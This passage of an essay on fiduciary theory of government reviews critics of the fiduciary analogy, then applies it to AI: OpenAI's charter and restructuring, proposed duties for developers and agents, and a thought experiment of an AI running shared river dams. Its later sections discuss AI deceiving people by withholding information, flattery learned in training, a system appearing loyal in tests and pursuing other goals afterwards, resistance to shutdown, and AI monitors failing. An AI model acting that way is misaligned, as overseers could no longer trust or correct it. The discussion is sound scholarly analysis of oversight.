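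It would still rule out giving the burglar's house to a minister's brother. Endicott would forbid that too, because he counts justice as part of the public good. The remaining disagreement is about whom the minister wrongs. Endicott derives duties to individuals from a primary duty to the community, while Criddle and Fox-Decent think the state owes its duty to the burglar directly. The difference matters most to people whom the rest of the community would willingly sacrifice.

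### The harm of a false promise

In *Leaders Are Not Fiduciaries*, Williams (2020) argues that a conscientious leader of a large and varied group cannot be a fiduciary for everyone in it, and that calling leaders fiduciaries does harm because it deceives the people the idea is meant to protect. Williams added in 2024 that leaders have to choose whose interests to put first, and often choose for reasons of their own. On this account, the threat of a lawsuit then sets them against the people they lead, when the law ought to encourage empathy. Williams thinks fiduciary duties have already undermined ethical behaviour among company directors and would do more damage in public life. In Williams's view, the law should try to make leaders trustworthy, and talk of fiduciary duty obscures whether they are.

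Part of this is a causal claim, and testing it would require comparing similar leaders with and without the duty. The history of Indigenous claims supports both sides. Elouise Cobell's suit made the Interior Department and its account holders bitter opponents for more than a decade. But officials withheld the golf club's lease from the Musqueam long before any lawsuit. The Banabans had no enforceable duty to sue on, and that does not seem to have made British officials more sympathetic. Williams's warning about false comfort is more persuasive. People who believe a duty protects them may stop watching the official who owes it, even though often no court will enforce it.

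In *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (*Ohio State Business Law Journal*, 2024), Kate Jackson tests agency and trust as models for public office. An agent takes instructions from a principal, but a whole people cannot give clear instructions, so somebody has to decide what it wants. Jackson expects judges and demagogues to take on that role. The trust model has a similar defect, because a trustee mainly carries out the settlor's plan, while citizens of a democracy are used to defining their own interests.

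Jackson imagines a prosecutor who wins election by promising to pursue white-collar crime, because her predecessors concentrated on property crimes by minorities. A judge with a different idea of impartiality could find that she had breached her duty. Another judge might strike down a climate law because the legislators had paid too little attention to research by fossil fuel companies. American courts do not generally review statutes for careless deliberation, so these are warnings about where the doctrine could lead. They are not far-fetched, since the Law Lords ruled against a cut in London's bus fares partly because it breached a fiduciary duty to ratepayers.

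If private law has to supply a model, Jackson prefers company law. Like public officials, directors serve a varied and changing group and answer to elections as well as courts. Judges protect shareholders' vote and access to information, and leave most other decisions to the directors. Velasco sees a difficulty in extending that restraint to government, because courts defer to directors on the ground that deference serves the shareholders, and that reason is specific to business. A shareholder with small stakes in fifty companies loses little if one of them takes a bold risk and fails, but most citizens have only one country and cannot spread their risk this way. Elections may give courts a different reason to defer to politicians, though a weaker one where the people affected cannot vote.

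### What is left of the moral claim

| Critic | Main target | What remains if the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Davis | Judicial enforcement, and borrowed private doctrine | The moral claim, and narrow bans on self-dealing |
| Leib and Galoob | The analogy, in some areas of law | The moral claim, with a good legal fit for judges |
| Endicott | The analogy | A duty to use power for the public good, owed first to the community |
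| Williams | The word, and the lawsuits it invites | A duty to be trustworthy, without a promise of loyalty to each person |
| Jackson | The analogy with agents and trustees, and rule by judges | Rules against self-dealing, and accountability through elections |

None of these critics thinks officials may use public power to enrich themselves. Davis points out other grounds for condemning corruption, such as the unequal access it gives to people who pay. The critics' objections are stronger against the more ambitious claim that fiduciary duty gives a state its right to rule. Miller, in *Political (Dis)Trust and Fiduciary Government*, calls theories "thick" if they rely this heavily on the fiduciary idea, for example to solve the problem of political authority, and distinguishes them from "thin" ones. A thin theory could be compatible with most of what Endicott says about flood boards and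 murderers.

Miller (2024), in *Fiduciary Representation*, argues that the theory's supporters partly invited these objections by overstating how closely public and private relationships match. Miller and Samuel Bray had already attacked the constitutional version, but it still has defenders. Garrison, Kerkhoff and Slattery (2026) argue that the Constitution's text confines the federal government to the powers that the people delegated to it, expressly or by implication. Their claim concerns which powers officials have, whereas Endicott and Williams mostly address how officials should use the powers they hold. Even if Endicott and Williams are both right, that doesn't settle whether Garrison and her colleagues are.

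## Whether the model fits powerful AI systems

Companies can also claim to hold power on everyone's behalf. In 2018 OpenAI wrote in its charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The charter was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

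### What became of the charter

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose founding certificate ruled out private gain. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) describes how that changed. In 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars, so it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. In October 2025, with the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it reorganised as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares, the power to appoint and remove directors, and a decisive role in safety and security decisions.

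Campaigners argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that ending nonprofit control of OpenAI would breach a fiduciary duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, the public. Not For Private Gain later counted OpenAI's charter among the commitments that survived, but not the nonprofit's governance of AGI once it is built. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed all mention of safety from its mission statement. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five principles without mentioning a fiduciary duty and promised to be transparent about when and why they change. A trustee usually cannot rewrite the terms of a trust by explaining the changes, but OpenAI wrote its own charter, so it is in effect both settlor and trustee.

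Humanity cannot sue to enforce a duty owed to it. Latsonas explains that enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, though shareholders can sue directors who ignore the public benefit, and finds it hard to see how so broad a duty could bind OpenAI at all.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce a narrower duty by suing for breach of a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so no trust existed. According to Michigan Public (2026), if Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit. On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected the claims after two hours of deliberation because Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reports. Like the Blood Tribe in Canada, he sued too late, and nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust.

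### Developer, operator or system

A duty to humanity is about as broad as a duty can be, but scholars who apply fiduciary law to AI have mostly started from a narrower group, the users of a particular system. They disagree about who owes those users the duty.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, assigns the fiduciary duty to the developer, which decides how to train an assistant, what it remembers and when it changes. People who use the assistant for months come to rely on these decisions but cannot inspect them. Lange accepts that control alone is not enough, because employers have it without being fiduciaries. There must also be an undertaking, as in the Canadian care-home case. Lange thinks a company gives one by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, which invites reliance. This would bind the company even if its terms of service denied it. A court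 might well disagree, since a friendly tone falls well short of a promise to put somebody's interests first.

Lange derives four duties from the undertaking:

- Loyalty: the developer may not let its interest in keeping people engaged shape the assistant at their expense.
- Care: it must look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as a growing delusion.
- Candour: it must announce important changes in advance, and must not build a companion that expresses a commitment the company will not keep.
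- Good faith: it may not remake an assistant to fit its own view of how people should use it, even if it announces the change and loses money by it.

Under Lange's proposal, a developer with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training. If that fails, it must stop the activity. Neutralising a conflict is harder here than in finance, because a developer may train an assistant on the same measure that brings in revenue, whereas an adviser's commission is separate from the advice. As in *Keech v. Sandford*, a breach does not require harm. Lange offers these duties as a way to organise companies, not as a ground for lawsuits, and leaves aside people who never chose to use the system.

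Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, begin with an organisation that already owes fiduciary duties, such as an investment adviser, and ask how it can automate its work without breaching them. They propose six steps for designing or auditing a system:

1. Establish the context in which it will work.
2. Identify the people it must serve.
3. Assess their interests.
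4. Decide how to combine those interests if they conflict.
5. Check that the system is loyal to them.
6. Check that it is as careful as the context demands.

In a hospital, a system might serve patients' best interests but simply obey the technicians who run it. The third step is particularly difficult because a program can try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, but many different goals fit the same behaviour. People also act against their own interests, which may be why they wanted a fiduciary. Benthall and Shekman suggest filling some gaps with the law's standards for what a reasonable person would want. They think their procedure may be necessary but is never sufficient. The organisation remains the fiduciary, much as Australian law treats a computer's welfare decision as the department head's own.

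The third candidate is the system itself. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to agents in the legal sense. A user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open what to sell, to whom and how, and a duty of loyalty would fill those gaps. Kolt discusses rules that would require the agent to disclose conflicts of interest and keep the user's information confidential, and another that would presume the agent disloyal until it explained how its actions helped the user.

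Kolt observes that translating loyalty into a working system is, on some level, the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals people set for it. So the law can describe loyalty in some detail, but engineers still have to build systems that act loyally. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a chatbot funded by payday lenders should disclose this when it recommends small-business loans. Erickson notes that no fiduciary duty now applies to chatbots, and accepts that the law could instead impose the duty on the company behind the chatbot.

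The first two proposals are more practical for the systems people use today, because a developer or a hospital can give an undertaking, own assets and appear in court. But holding a developer responsible protects people only while the developer controls what the system does.

### Entrustment, discretion and exit

An AI system that governs would be a harder test of the fiduciary model. Suppose several countries let an AI system run every dam on a river they share. It does this far better than any ministry, and after some years no engineer can work out its reasons for releasing water.

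Entrustment might fit this system better than it fits most states. The countries could sign a treaty that grants the power, fixes its purpose and names the people the system must serve. But the system could also gain power as one ministry after another deferred to its advice, until nobody felt able to overrule it. It would then have a trustee's duties but no right to remain in the role, like the neighbour who takes over the six-year-old's trust.

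Discretion is the element that existing systems most plainly have, as the vague instruction to make $1 million shows. So far, the claim that people cannot leave these systems rests mostly on argument. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can usually switch to another, though she may lose months of history, so she is more like a solicitor's client than a subject of a state. Nobody has built the river system, but a farmer on the river could escape its power only by moving away. The public model therefore fits the river system much better than the chatbot.

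A powerful AI system would also have to be loyal to many people at once. If 900 households want water released and the release would flood 100 others, the system might estimate each household's losses far more accurately than officials could, but those estimates would not settle whether to maximise the total benefit or spare the 100. Kolt thinks loyalty to a single user is too narrow a goal, and that a widely used system could never obtain the consent of all its principals. Criddle and Fox-Decent require only that power can be interpreted as exercised on behalf of everyone subject to it. A very capable system could nominally meet that test by composing a plausible justification for almost any release.

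### A ruler whose reasons nobody can follow

Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. For example, a diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it is difficult.

Rost's test case is much like the river example. A system far more capable than any human institution does one limited job under a constitution. Human institutions keep all other powers, may suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. He applies six standards, first to an existing institution and then to this case.

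| Standard | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for the far more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | A secret risk score used in American sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers inspect, question and sanction it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictator, limited to six months | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
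| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it keep to what lower levels cannot do? | National parliaments' power to challenge draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | If it breaks down, does the rest of government survive? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

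The four failures would persist however people built the system. Rost, however, thinks design could fix two of them. Several systems that check one another would reduce the danger of a single breakdown, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Those limits would be under constant pressure, because legislatures would be tempted to hand over more work to whatever did it best, and a crisis could extend the system's role before anyone had authorised it.

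The other two failures come from the gap in ability. Better tools may make an opaque system readable, but they would not help if its reasoning were beyond human understanding even with full access. People dominated by an institution can usually reform it or replace its officials, but neither would close a gap in ability. Rost adds that checks which normally back one another up would fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can replace its governor. But each check depends on somebody being able to judge how well the bank is doing.

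Rost thinks fiduciary theory suits such a system best, because it does not require the governed to choose their fiduciary. But the gap also undermines this theory the most, since Rost thinks the arrangement must be revocable and the beneficiaries must be able to assess the fiduciary's performance. Private law requires less. The six-year-old cannot assess his trustee, but the law protects him because a judge can. The farmer on the river similarly needs a judge, or some other overseer, who can understand the case.

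Some rules are easy for that judge to apply. In *Keech*, Lord King needed to know only who had taken the lease, not whether it was a good bargain. A flat ban on the system acquiring money, computing power or authority beyond its task could work the same way, as long as somebody could see what it had acquired. But the judge could not use any flat ban to tell whether a release of water had been fair to the 100 households.

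Rost's conclusion rests on argument, not experiment. One objection is that a ruler defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the standards can be met, but not that this ruler could have met them. Rost also concedes that if the ruler's reasoning turns out to be merely opaque, the failure of legitimacy becomes an engineering problem.

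### Evidence on candour and motive

The law requires a human agent to tell the principal anything the agent knows that the principal would want to know. Kolt calls it an open scientific question what an AI agent knows and whether it reports this accurately. Kolt also cites research in which AI systems deceived people, for example by withholding information. In 2025 Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursued interests of their own.

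Developers can also withhold information. Lange cites a study of Replika, an AI companion app. After an undisclosed update changed the companion's behaviour, the share of posts about mental health in the users' community rose roughly fivefold. This is good evidence that a sudden change can distress people, but a warning might not have made the change much less upsetting.

The duties Lange sets out also depend on the developer's motives. A developer might choose a design that stops it from reading users' conversations. This choice legitimately limits how much monitoring it owes them if the aim is to protect their privacy, but breaches its duty of care if the aim is to avoid learning about harm. Lange would have developers document their reasons for others to review, but a careful company, like a careful official, could write a record that hides the real reason.

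Researchers could test an AI system's motives in a way that no court can test an official's. They could give the system the same task again with one fact changed, whereas a judge cannot rerun the mayor's decision about the swimming pools without her grudge. In the river example, they could present the same drought many times and vary only which country's harvest was at risk. If the water releases consistently favoured one country, the researchers would know that the country had made a difference, though not why. The test would help only if somebody already suspected which fact to change.

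### Who would examine the systems

Lange would have outside reviewers check developers' judgement of how much monitoring they can afford. The reviewers should have no commercial tie to the developer, should see its training data, monitoring and cost models, and should be free to publish what they find. How much they could achieve would depend largely on where they got these powers. The auditor in Westminster could demand any document because a statute let him. Reviewers whom a company admits by agreement could embarrass it with a report, which might be quite effective, but they could not order it to withdraw a model or compensate anyone.

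Human reviewers would also struggle to keep up with systems that work much faster than people and on a far larger scale. Kolt thinks using other AI agents to monitor these systems is promising but potentially dangerous. The monitors could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and people who trusted the monitors might rely on those agents more. A second system could check every release of water on the river, but the farmer would then have to trust two systems whose reasoning she could not follow. Even when monitoring finds a problem, somebody still has to act on it.

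### Built-in loyalty and missing sanctions

Some differences between AI systems and states help the fiduciary model, while others harm it. One that helps is that developers can, to some extent, test a system on many simulated droughts before it controls a dam, see whom it favours, correct it and test it again, which nobody can do with a future minister.

Supporters of built-in loyalty can argue that it would be better than anything private law has achieved. The law restrains trustees because they have interests of their own, and its strictest rules assume that some will give in to temptation. People find it hard to live up to Birks's ideal of acting without regard to one's own advantage, but a system with no wish for money or status might come closer. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a very capable system would accept correction after reasoning that human trust makes for better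 government.

Lange cites research suggesting that a standard training method teaches AI assistants to flatter people, because human raters reward agreement. Rost warns that a system could also appear loyal during tests and pursue other goals afterwards. The developer, which has interests of its own, decides whom the system is trained to be loyal to. Even if training produced a loyal system, it would not meet Criddle's republican standard, because people would still depend on the goodwill of a power they could not contest.

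Legal penalties can deter a state because it has a treasury, and its officials because they care about their reputations and liberty. Kolt points out that an AI agent does not by default value money or freedom, so the threat of a fine or prison may not affect it. A developer could train it to value them, but Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve". A system that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

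This matters less for equity's usual remedies. A court does not need to frighten anybody to transfer a lease or replace a trustee. People could retrain a disloyal system, reverse some of its decisions and collect compensation from the developer or operator. Most of this works only while they can still stop the system. Kolt notes that a shutdown may do too much harm when much depends on an agent, and towns along the river would soon depend on this one. If the system could resist, it would have to accept limits voluntarily, or developers would have to build limits it could not overcome. Rost finds no demonstrated way to do that for a system that capable.

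Critics can therefore say that a fiduciary duty for such a system is only an aspiration. The history of Indigenous claims supports them, since governments that called themselves trustees often mistreated people who had no court to turn to. Defenders can answer that an AI system can be trained and tested, unlike the colonial official who set the Banabans' royalty, and that a duty can shape its conduct even if no judge enforces it. That is a good answer if the training works and the tests would reveal a failure. Neither is certain, so the countries on the river would be unwise to hand the dams over to the system before they had another way to run them.
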